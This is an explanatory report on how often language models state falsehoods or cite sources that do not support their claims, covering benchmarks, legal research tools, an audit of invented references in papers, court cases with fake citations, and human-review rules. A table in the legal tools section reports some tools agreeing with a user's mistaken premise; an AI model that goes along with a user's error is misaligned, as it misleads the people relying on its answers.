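Search helped both models greatly with research and medicine. With search, the failure rates rose by two or three percentage points for GPT-5.2 in law and Claude in programming, but this could be chance. A true claim with an unsuitable citation also counts as a failure, so the share of Claude's claims that were actually false may be below 30%. Both models now have several successors.

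On the research questions, Fan and colleagues also reported the two kinds of failure separately. Search cut the share of claims with a bad reference from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2 and from 39% to 7% for Claude. The share whose content the source did not support also fell but remained higher, going from 74% to 52% for GPT-5.2 and from 84% to 30% for Claude. In one failed claim, the model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but wrote that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", which its designers deliberately excluded.

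The type of source may explain the gap between the two models. GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers, while Claude more often cited encyclopedic pages. Many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the search results. GPT-5.2 may therefore have chosen the more authoritative sources and done worse because it could not read them in full.

Depending on the model, 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared in later answers in the same conversation. A user who sees a false reference again may mistake the repetition for confirmation.

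The judge makes mistakes too. On about 120 claims from the research questions, it agreed with the consensus of two human annotators on 88% of decisions about content, while the annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%. A gap of a few points between two models may therefore mean little, but judging errors probably don't explain the large drops in research and medicine.

### Answers from a supplied document

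Supplying the document removes the risk of a bad search, but errors remain. In FACTS Grounding, the model must answer a human-written request using only a supplied document of up to 32,000 tokens. A response passes only if it properly addresses the request and the document supports every claim that needs support. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed on 74% of requests, GPT-5 on 70% and Gemini 3 Pro on 69%. GPT-5.2 led in March 2026 with 76%, according to The Aggregate Digest. Although Gemini 3 Pro did slightly worse here than Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was well ahead on the closed-book and search questions, so an upgrade that improves recall and search may not make summaries more faithful.

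A pass rate of 74% is compatible with a low error rate per claim, because a response fails if it contains even one unsupported claim. If a response contained 30 claims, each with an independent 99% chance of being supported, it would pass 74% of the time.

The scores may also be too low. Two language models act as judges, and Cheng and colleagues compared them with human graders on 320 responses. The published figures imply that the humans accepted 79%, while one judge accepted 77% and the other 64%. The judges also missed many faults. Of the 68 responses the humans rejected, one judge rejected 33 and the other 46. The test is better for comparing models than for estimating how often a summary contains an error.

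### News answers

Retrieval is harder for news because the facts change and old pages stay online. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, led the largest study of this problem, reported in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In June and July 2025, journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages.

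According to an EBU press release (2025), 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, appeared in 20%. The 45% includes sourcing problems, so it is not a hallucination rate. The 20% is closer to one, although it includes statements that were once true.

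The full report by the EBU and BBC found significant sourcing issues in 72% of Gemini's answers and in fewer than 25% of the answers from each of the other assistants. A fault in how Gemini attached its sources could therefore account for much of the overall rate of sourcing issues.

On questions about BBC news, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study, published in February 2025, to 37% in the newer one, ASIS International reported. The newer study did not test the assistants without retrieval, so it cannot show how much retrieval helped. The journalists also worked for organizations with an interest in how assistants credit their work, which may have made them stricter about sourcing.

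### Legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues tested whether retrieval had solved the problem of false answers in law, as some vendors had suggested. They wrote or collected 202 questions, including general research questions, questions about differences between courts and over time, questions with false premises, and questions about simple facts of cases. They registered the questions in advance, ran them on Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI in March and April 2024 and on Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in late May 2024, and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported it.

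Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of questions, Westlaw's tool on about 33%, and GPT-4, working without retrieved documents, on 43%. Some of the difference came from questions the tools didn't fully answer. Ask Practical Law AI, which searched only a collection of articles, gave an incomplete answer or none to 62% of the questions. When it and Westlaw's tool answered, they were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they contained more claims that could be wrong.

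The researchers inferred what had gone wrong by comparing each answer with the documents the tool had retrieved. The table shows how often each cause contributed to a hallucinated answer. One answer could have several causes.

| Cause | Lexis+ AI (%) | Westlaw (%) | Ask Practical Law AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the most relevant sources | 47 | 20 | 34 |
| Source did not apply, for example because a court had overruled it | 38 | 23 | 34 |
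| Faulty reasoning or misreading | 28 | 61 | 49 |
| Agreement with the user's mistake | 6 | 0 | 3 |

Better search would have helped Lexis+ AI most. Westlaw's tool often retrieved relevant cases but misinterpreted them, so a better model would have helped it more than a better search engine.

These rates are for products from spring 2024. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the tests. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study did not cover LexisNexis's Protégé or Westlaw's newer CoCounsel, both released in 2025, and that both companies disputed the results. Thomson Reuters said its internal tests had found a lower rate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gave 17% to 33% as the rate for legal research systems in June 2026.

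LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) summarizes a report by the testing firm Vals AI, which in July 2025 compared three specialist legal tools with ChatGPT with web search. Accuracy was 78% to 81% for the legal tools, 80% for ChatGPT and 69% for human lawyers. All of the systems did worse on questions that required a survey of all 50 states, with accuracy falling by 14 points. The questions and grading differed from those of Magesh and colleagues, so the results do not show how much legal tools improved between the two tests.

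LLRX also describes a randomized trial with 127 law students. Students who used Vincent AI, a retrieval tool, produced about as many hallucinations as students who used no AI. Those who used OpenAI's o1-preview without retrieval wrote better analysis but produced more hallucinations. The trial measured the students' finished work, so the results reflect their own checking as well as the tools' output.

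Newer products still make such errors. In April 2026, a US appeals court found false quotations in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel, though the cases cited in the brief were real. No error rate is available for CoCounsel.

### Why a citation can discourage checking

A citation makes an answer easier to check by showing the reader where to look, but the reader still has to open the source, find the passage, judge whether the source is authoritative and compare it with the claim. This is slow. Fan and colleagues' two postgraduate annotators needed around ten hours to extract and check about 120 claims from ten answers.

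A busy reader may check only that a link works, since this takes seconds. That check catches invented sources, which search has already made much less common, but it doesn't show whether a source supports the claim. In HalluHard's research questions, the sources failed to support 30% to 52% of claims even with search. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which Magesh and colleagues consider true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents.

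Magesh and colleagues argue that these errors may be more dangerous than invented cases, because a real citation makes a wrong answer look reliable. Trusting such an answer would be an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence contradicts it. Their study graded answers and did not observe readers, so it does not show how often people fail to check the citations.

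A reader who checks only that a cited case exists and is on the right subject can miss an error. Lexis+ AI generated the claim that Missouri had made unauthorized sleeping on state-owned land a crime, and cited *Byrd v. State*. The case is real and concerns that law, but the Missouri Supreme Court's decision in it struck the law down.

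## How often do false statements reach finished work?

The best measurements are of scientific papers. In August 2025, an estimated 0.2% to 1.9% of the references in new papers, depending on the collection, were to works that do not exist. Courts have dealt with more than 2,300 cases involving material that AI made up, but that count can't be converted into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. For business reports and government documents, the evidence is mostly individual incidents.

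### An audit of 111 million references

References are unusually easy to check because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. Most of the papers came from three preprint servers, where researchers post work before peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The rest were a 10% sample of recent journal articles in PubMed Central, a biomedical archive.

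Software extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in an index built from two large research catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This step found 95.1% of the references. Many of the others were not academic works, or had titles the software had misread. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, removed references unlikely to be academic, which left 2.33% unmatched, and a second attempt at extracting the titles cut this to 1.54%. The researchers then looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar and accepted any that had a clear record there or were listed as cited by several papers.

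A reference that fails all these checks may still be real, for example if it cites an obscure journal. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimated the overall share of invented references rather than judging each one. They took the failure rate before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 as the normal level of error and counted only the excess as invented. If 1% of references had failed in 2021 and 1.4% in 2025, they would have estimated that 0.4% of the 2025 references were invented. The actual failure rate was fairly stable until late 2022 and then climbed, most steeply from mid-2024.

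| Collection | References checked (millions) | Invented, August 2025 (%) | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 | 0.39 | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 | 0.21 | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 | 1.91 | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 | 0.27 | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate from these trends that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. This figure is less exact than it looks, because they assume that the trends up to August continued to the end of the year, and because nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the number appears to be scaled up from the 10% sample.

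The evidence that language models caused the rise is fairly strong. Across arXiv's subfields, invented references were more common where abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same was true of individual papers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise came well after ChatGPT's release because models only later gained search and research tools that produce citations automatically. Web search sharply reduced bad references in the HalluHard results, but the number of invented references could still have risen if those tools led many more authors to let a model choose their references.

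Most affected papers contain only a few invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. The average arXiv paper in the audit has 30 references, so a rate of 0.39% means about one invented reference for every eight or nine papers. Spot checks easily miss errors this sparse. If one of a paper's 30 references is fake, a reader who looks up five at random has a one-in-six chance of finding it.

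The names of the supposed authors may not arouse suspicion either. Some match no real researcher, but the rest tend to belong to prominent researchers, who have 69% more publications than those named in comparable real references. People who cite invented works tend to be less experienced. On arXiv, the last authors of their papers, often the senior members of a team, had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those in a comparison group. Small teams also cited invented works at higher rates than large ones. This may be because a larger team has more people who might notice a false reference, but large and small teams may differ in other ways too.

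### Moderation and peer review

arXiv's moderators screen papers before posting them. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected and found several times as many invented references, proportionally, as in accepted papers. Even so, they estimate that 78.8% of all the invented references submitted to arXiv passed moderation. The moderators were not auditing reference lists, so this figure does not measure how well people find false references when they look for them. The moderators probably rejected many of these papers for other faults.

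Journals did not remove most of the invented references either. The researchers traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Some of the unmatched references must be real works that the software failed to find. Nobody had a reason to delete those, so any counted as invented would make the 85.3% too high. The comparison also leaves out preprints that journals rejected, so peer review may have stopped more invented references than the comparison shows.

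More prestigious journals did not consistently have lower rates. Rates were highest in the tenth of journals with the least scientific impact and lowest in the tenth with the most, but among the journals in between they varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

### What the audit could have miscounted

The estimate could be too high if references became harder to match after 2022 for reasons unrelated to AI, such as authors citing more recent work that the catalogues had not yet added. But Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they varied their methods, and slow cataloguing would not explain why papers with more signs of AI writing had more unmatched references. The estimate could also be too low if AI tools helped authors correct ordinary mistakes, since the normal level of error would then have fallen.

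The audit checked only for titles that do not exist, so it would usually miss a real title with the wrong authors. It would also usually miss a real paper that does not support the claim it is cited for, which Zhao and colleagues believe is a more common problem. On HalluHard's research questions, when the models had web search, they made this error much more often than they gave a bad reference.

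The audit may also have missed some invented references because they were listed in Google Scholar. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries there for works that do not exist but appear in other papers' reference lists. If several authors had copied the same invented reference, the audit could have counted it as real in its last step. An author who checks a reference by searching for its title could make the same mistake.

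### Invented cases in court

Courts provide the longest public record of individual errors. *AI Hallucination Cases*, compiled by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher at the business school HEC Paris, lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually fake citations. It also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed, but leaves out allegations that no court has addressed.

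| Date | Cases listed |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | 129 |
| October 2025 | 486 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

The first figure comes from The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, the second from Cronkite News (2025) and the third from the database. Vaquill, a legal technology company, recorded the October 2026 total, which included 1,492 cases in the United States. The latest count is from *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

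The total is still rising, but new cases may have become less frequent. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, but part of it may be due to a delay in finding cases. The database grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, more than the 117 cases listed for the quarter to date, so some of the additions were probably older decisions, and the figures for recent quarters may still rise.

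People without lawyers account for most of the cases. Of the 324 US cases listed in October 2025, Cronkite News attributed 189 to people representing themselves, 128 to lawyers and two to judges. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) provisionally attributed 64% of the entries in his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. The tracker includes suspected and disputed incidents, and Lee warns that the percentages do not show which group makes more errors. People representing themselves could file most of the fake citations because more of them use chatbots, or because they have no access to a legal database for checking the output.

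Penalties for AI errors in court filings vary widely. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the other side questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, largely because they had defended the fake cases instead of correcting the error. More recently, a judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a case in which a federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other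 side's legal costs.

A warning does not always stop a lawyer from citing made-up cases. Scientific American describes a lawyer whom the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned in April 2026. After learning that he had cited a made-up precedent, he promised not to do it again, then cited more nonexistent cases "at the end of the very next sentence".

### The prosecutor who cited *R v J*

In England, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the public prosecutor for England and Wales, cited a nonexistent case in its decision to continue prosecuting a 14-year-old boy for an offence he allegedly committed when he was 11. *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) and *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) describe the High Court's October 2026 judgment on the boy's challenge to that decision.

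A senior prosecutor made that decision on 21 April 2026 and wrote a record of the reasons. The record referred three times to *R v J*, supposedly a 2024 Court of Appeal decision. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision to prosecute six days later. The CPS did not disclose the record to the boy's lawyers until 7 October, and they then found that *R v J* does not exist.

In a witness statement dated 15 October, the prosecutor said that she had cited the nonexistent case in error and had meant *R v JTB*, a real House of Lords decision from 2009. The boy's lawyers argued that *R v JTB* did not contain the legal principles she had cited either. The judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that it made no difference to the outcome. They did not consider the principles wrong in law. The boy's barrister accepted that several were uncontroversial, and the judges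 rejected her criticisms of the others.

The judgment does not mention AI or explain where the citation came from, so it does not establish that a language model invented the case. But the CPS had already admitted in July of that year that AI had produced fake cases in its submissions to the High Court in an extradition appeal. LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026) reports that there were two fake cases and that they were discovered before the hearing.

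*R v J* remained in the record for more than five months, even though a second senior prosecutor had confirmed the decision. The error was discovered about a week after the CPS disclosed the record to lawyers who had a strong reason to question it. It is unclear whether the Chief Crown Prosecutor looked up any of the citations, so the incident shows only that a second person's approval does not guarantee that anyone has checked the sources.

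### Reports by Deloitte and KPMG

Outsiders sometimes check consultants' reports, even though there is usually no opposing lawyer to do so. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that Deloitte's A$440,000 report to the Australian government cited works that do not exist. In 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee after admitting that it had used generative AI to help write the report (Willison, 2025).

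In June 2026, GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-generated text and false references, found invented citations in a KPMG report about AI. *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026) covered the findings and GPTZero's warning that such citations were becoming more common. GPTZero has a commercial interest in that warning, but anyone can check whether a cited work exists.

In both cases, outsiders found the errors in a published document. Outsiders never see most of the reports that consultants write for clients or that officials write for one another, so a false reference in one of these could go unnoticed unless someone inside the organization looks it up.

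### Why the number of cases is not an error rate

A fake citation enters Charlotin's database only if the person filing the document misses the error, the opposing side or the judge notices it, and the judge discusses it in a decision that Charlotin can find. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, opposing lawyers often find the fakes, and judges sometimes do. If the parties settle before the judge rules, there may be no decision.

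Many court decisions are also hard to find. The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (March 2025) described a Westlaw search and called the 11 opinions "just the tip of the iceberg" because most US cases are in state trial courts, whose opinions rarely reach Westlaw. The known cases are therefore a minimum, and the true number could be many times higher.

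More use of AI can increase the number of false statements in finished work even if models make fewer errors. Suppose lawyers use AI for 10,000 filings in one year and 2% of them, or 200, reach the court with an invented case. If lawyers use AI for 50,000 filings the next year and the rate falls to 1%, 500 will reach the court with an invented case. AI use has grown. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students working at firms over the summer, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. But the survey does not show how many filings they drafted with it.

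The number of invented cases in a filing also depends on how many cases it cites. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) compared how often successive ChatGPT models invented cases when drafting legal documents. GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations, a higher rate than a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. The experiment covered eight generations of models and 92 drafting prompts, according to *Legal Hallucination*, a page about it. Newer models also cited more cases per document, including more obscure ones that are harder to check. For example, a hypothetical brief with ten citations and an 8% error rate would have 0.8 invented cases on average, while one with 20 citations and a 6% error rate would have 1.2. GPT-5.1 has had several successors, so its rate may not apply to current models.

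Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park attempted a study of all legal filings, which would avoid the problem of undetected cases. They examined millions of filings from 2015 to 2025. In their abstract, available in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026), they report that roughly 6% of citations were defective every year, including the years before generative AI, with no spike in invalid citations.

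This result counts against the idea that invented cases had become a large share of legal citations by 2025, because an increase of several percentage points should have been visible in the filings. It does not show that invented cases are harmless or rare in absolute terms. If 0.4% of legal citations were invented, about the same rate as on arXiv, the defective share would rise from 6% to about 6.4%, and ordinary variation could hide the difference. Zhao and colleagues could detect a rise of that size on arXiv because far fewer references failed their checks to begin with. The result also does not support their view that such errors are probably more common in fields like law, where references are harder to check automatically.

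Even the audit of scientific papers cannot show what share of invented references authors catch, because nobody knows how many of the references came from language models. In experiments from 2023 to 2025 that Zhao and colleagues cite, between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references that models generated were false. The much lower rates in finished papers could mean that authors catch most invented references, or that they still find most of their references without AI. If models supplied 5% of arXiv references and invented 30% of those, 1.5% of references in drafts would be invented, and a rate of 0.39% in finished papers would mean that authors had removed about three-quarters of them. If models supplied only 2% and invented 20% of those, 0.4% of references in drafts would be invented, and authors would have caught almost none.

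## Why treat a model's output as a draft, and who requires it?

The case for treating a model's output as a draft is that models make errors that readers cannot spot from the writing style, and that someone with access to the sources can correct those errors with less effort than writing the text from scratch. AI developers, professional bodies, courts and newsrooms all require some form of review, but they differ on what the reviewer has to do, and only some require a check of individual statements.

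### The argument for draft review

The argument has five premises:

1. The output contains errors.
2. The text does not reveal which statements are wrong.
3. Checking the text costs less than writing it.
4. The reviewer can find the errors.
5. Other people can hold a person responsible for the result, but not a model.

Studies can test whether a draft contains errors, whether the errors are visible, and whether a reviewer can find them. Whether checking takes less work than writing depends mostly on the task. The premise about responsibility concerns law and institutions more than models.

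A long memo full of obscure facts will probably contain errors, even if one of the best current models wrote it. By contrast, reviewers don't need to look for faulty steps in a mathematical proof that a proof checker such as Lean has accepted, because the software has already verified every step.

Errors in a model's output can be hard to see. In 2023, the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* attached one of ChatGPT's invented decisions to his ruling, with a watermark to warn readers not to cite it. UNC Law Library reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main US legal databases, at first took in the full text of the fake decision and added links to its citations. Both removed the text within a few days. The episode is little evidence of what careful readers would miss, but it shows how closely an invented decision can resemble a real one. Other errors are easy to see, such as a table whose figures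 don't add up to the stated total, or a program that crashes when someone runs it. Because not all errors are like that, a reviewer can't skip everything that looks fine.

Checking clearly takes less time than writing when the reviewer can compare the output with an original, as when a translator corrects a machine translation of a short article. It can take longer when each claim needs its own search. Fan and colleagues' annotators took about five minutes a claim. At that pace, a memo with 20 claims takes an hour and forty minutes to check, and someone who knows the subject might write it faster. Some short sentences take especially long to check, such as "no court has ever considered this question", because the reviewer has to repeat the whole search.

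A reviewer can find an error in a claim, such as a filing deadline set by statute, if the claim has a definite source that the reviewer can open and understand. Omissions are harder to find, because if a model describes a legal rule correctly but leaves out an exception, every sentence in the draft may pass the check. Reviewers also need expertise, and a patient who asks a chatbot to interpret a scan usually can't tell whether it has read the scan correctly. Experiments have measured how many errors reviewers catch in practice, and the case for treating output as a draft depends heavily on the results.

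A person should do the review because a person can be held responsible for the output. Software can do some of the checking, and UNC Law Library recommends automated citation checkers as one aid, but a court can fine a lawyer but not a model. Responsibility matters little when someone asks a chatbot about a film out of curiosity, because nobody else relies on the answer. Being responsible for output also doesn't necessarily mean reading it first. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025), a model policy from an American journalism institute, makes journalists responsible for everything they publish, yet allows chatbots to answer readers without prior human review. In those cases it relies on safeguards, verified training material and regular monitoring by editors.

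Treating a model's output as a draft is right only when checking it takes less work than writing the text and the reviewer can find the errors. If checking takes more work, the person should write the text themselves. If the reviewer cannot find the errors, the organization needs a different reviewer or should not use the output.

### What a review consists of

In a real review, the reviewer lists the checkable claims, opens a source for each one, corrects or deletes whatever the sources do not support, and signs the result.

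Suppose a draft report includes this made-up sentence: "The city's parking levy, introduced in 2019 and the first in the country, cut car commuting by 12% in two years, according to the transport department." It contains five claims: that the levy began in 2019, that it was the country's first, that car commuting fell by 12% in two years, that the levy caused the fall, and that the transport department said so.

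The reviewer opens the department's evaluation. It confirms the date and the 12%, but the figure is for all traffic in the city centre, and a new tram line opened in the same period. The reviewer therefore changes "car commuting" to "city-centre traffic" and replaces "cut" with a wording that does not claim a cause. The evaluation doesn't mention whether other cities had levies, so although "the first in the country" may well be true, the reviewer has to remove it unless another source supports it. Signing then records who is responsible for any remaining errors.

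Someone reading for plausibility asks only whether a sentence makes sense and fits what they already know. This can catch absurdities and contradictions, but it is a weak test of a language model's output because pretraining rewards text that resembles true text. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 warned that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful. Users who find a model reliable on subjects they know may stop checking it on subjects they don't.

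Even a reviewer who opens the source can stop checking too early. UNC Law Library describes a plan by Lexis to label four kinds of invented authority in its database, each of which takes a different check to find.

| What the model invented | What the reviewer has to do |
|---|---|
| The whole citation | Look it up and find nothing |
| A case name, attached to the real citation of an unrelated case | Compare the name in the draft with the case that comes up |
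| A quotation from a real case | Search the decision for the words |
| What a real case decided | Read the decision |

A lawyer who only looks up each citation will catch the first of these but may miss the other three. Reading the decision takes longest, but it is the only reliable way to find a false account of what the court held.

### What AI developers require

OpenAI's GPT-4 report told users to take great care in high-stakes settings. It listed human review as one possible precaution, along with giving the model additional context and avoiding high-stakes uses altogether, and left the choice to the user.

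The company's current rules are stricter. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", but do not define "review". The areas include law, medicine, employment, credit, insurance and housing. The actions include submissions, so a program that drafted and filed court documents without anyone reading them would break the policy.

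A separate clause covers tailored advice that requires a licence. It prohibits building or offering an AI tool that gives others such advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". The previous wording, from October 2025, prohibited the "provision" of such advice, which left some doubt about whom it covered. The new wording clearly applies to people who offer tools to others, not to a tenant who asks ChatGPT about their own lease.

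Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists eleven high-risk areas, including legal and medical advice, hiring, exam grading and public benefits. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. In these areas, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" the model's recommendation before it reaches an individual who might rely on it or is used to carry out a decision. The reviewer must have the training or experience to evaluate the output, a licence if the law requires one, and the authority to change the recommendation. The reviewer remains responsible for the recommendation's accuracy. The individual must also be told that AI was involved.

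The policy defines a qualified person but not a meaningful review, and it does not mention sources. It also exempts some decisions that are wholly favourable to the individual, where the law allows. An insurer can let Claude approve a claim in full without human review, but a person must review a refusal or partial payment. The exemption shows that the rule is mainly meant to protect individuals from harm. If a model approved a claim based on a clause it had invented in the insurance policy, nobody would have to check the approval.

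Anthropic has narrowed its review requirement. An earlier policy required a qualified professional to review any content in the listed fields that a business provided to its consumers, "prior to dissemination". In 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* explained that the requirements did not apply to dealings between businesses. The current version exempts internal drafting and research, as well as business work that does not give advice or make decisions about a specific individual. The requirement would probably not cover a consultant's report with invented references, like the one Deloitte wrote for the Australian government.

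Developers also have limited ways to enforce such rules. Anthropic monitors use of its products and can suspend customers, but the text of a conversation doesn't usually show whether a qualified person read the answer before passing it on.

### Rules for lawyers and court filings

The American Bar Association, the largest association of US lawyers, advised in July 2024 that a lawyer who relies on generative AI's output without an appropriate degree of independent verification could violate the duty of competence. This guidance, Formal Opinion 512, is advisory, but it interprets model rules of conduct that most states have adopted in some form.

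The appropriate amount of verification depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who wants summaries of many contracts, for example, might first compare a sample of summaries with the contracts. If the sample is accurate, the lawyer can reasonably save time by not reading every contract. But even after checking 50 summaries and finding no errors, the lawyer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 6% of the summaries are faulty.

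The opinion sets a stricter standard for court filings. Before filing, lawyers must review the output, including its citations, and correct misstatements of law or fact. They must also look for controlling authority that the model left out, which checking the draft's claims would not reveal.

Florida has since put part of this duty into a court rule. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026) changed the rule so that everyone who signs a filing represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The rule took effect on 15 June 2026 and applies to lawyers and to people representing themselves. After giving the signer notice and a chance to respond, a judge may impose penalties ranging from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

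The wording is stricter than an older part of the same rule, under which signers represent that there are good grounds for the document "to the best of" their knowledge, information and belief. The new clause has no such qualification, so a signer who honestly believed a fake case was real has still made a false representation. Judges can take honesty into account, since the rule allows sanctions without requiring them.

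The rule does not mention AI. Several of Florida's judicial circuits had issued orders requiring filers to disclose AI use and certify accuracy, but the Supreme Court barred such local requirements when it adopted the new rule. One of these orders, the Seventh Judicial Circuit of Florida's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) by Filers of Court Documents* (2026), required filers to take steps to verify "all information" in their filings. The statewide clause applies whether or not anyone used AI, but it covers only legal authorities. A model's false summary of a medical record would not breach it, although the signer might lack good grounds for the document. It is also unclear whether citing a real case with a correct citation would breach the clause if the case does not support the argument, because "accurately cited" could refer to the reference alone or to what the case decided.

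### The Associated Press standard

The Associated Press (AP) news agency told its staff to treat any output from a generative AI tool as "unvetted source material". The standard dates from 16 August 2023, according to Poynter (2023). Journalists had to apply their editorial judgment and AP's usual sourcing standards to the output, and were not allowed to use ChatGPT to create publishable content.

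Treating a model's output as "source material" is stricter than treating it as a "draft". An editor expects to publish most of a draft after corrections, but a reporter cannot publish any of an unvetted tip until something else confirms it.

AP later permitted some drafting. Barrett's *Updates to generative AI standards* announced experiments that included translating AP stories into Spanish. A journalist's own work had to come first, and a journalist had to edit and vet the result before publication. MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the permitted uses also included early research, transcription and document summaries. A journalist must review all output, and AI may not replace fact-checking or the verification of sources. AP may have changed details since then, because White's *AP Updates Newsroom Standards on AI* (2026) lists an announcement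 of updated standards in October.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. This requirement does not yet apply. The EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026. For the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). For AI in products already subject to EU safety law, listed in Annex I, the start date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

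The European Commission's *Article 14*, as amended, is mainly about design. Providers, the companies that develop the systems, must build them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, to interpret, disregard or reverse its output, to stop the system, and to "remain aware" of automation bias.

None of this requires anyone to check a particular statement, except when a system identifies a person remotely from biometric data such as a face. In that case, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if the law considers it disproportionate.

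In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) found that the Act divides responsibility unevenly between providers and the organizations that use the systems, and that its duty concerning automation bias will be hard to enforce. They also argue that the Act's focus on providers fails to deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. For instance, an official with 200 files to approve in a day may know all about automation bias and still have no time to question the output.

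An ordinary chatbot that helps someone write a report is generally not a high-risk system, so Article 14 does not cover most of the errors described so far.

### A person present, a check of each claim, or a signature

The rules ask for quite different things, although people often describe all of them as "human review".

| Rule | Must a person be involved? | Must someone check each claim? | Must someone sign? |
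|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, for high-stakes actions and licensed advice | Not stated | No |
| Anthropic | Yes, a qualified person who can change the output | Not stated, but the review must be "meaningful" | No, but the reviewer remains responsible |
| Bar association opinion | Yes, the lawyer | For court filings, yes; otherwise it depends on the tool and task | Not under the opinion itself |
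| Supreme Court of Florida | Yes, the signer | Legal authorities only | Yes |
| AP, 2023 standard | Yes, a journalist | Yes, to AP's usual sourcing standards | No |
| European Commission, Article 14 | Yes, someone who can override the system | No, except for biometric matches | No |

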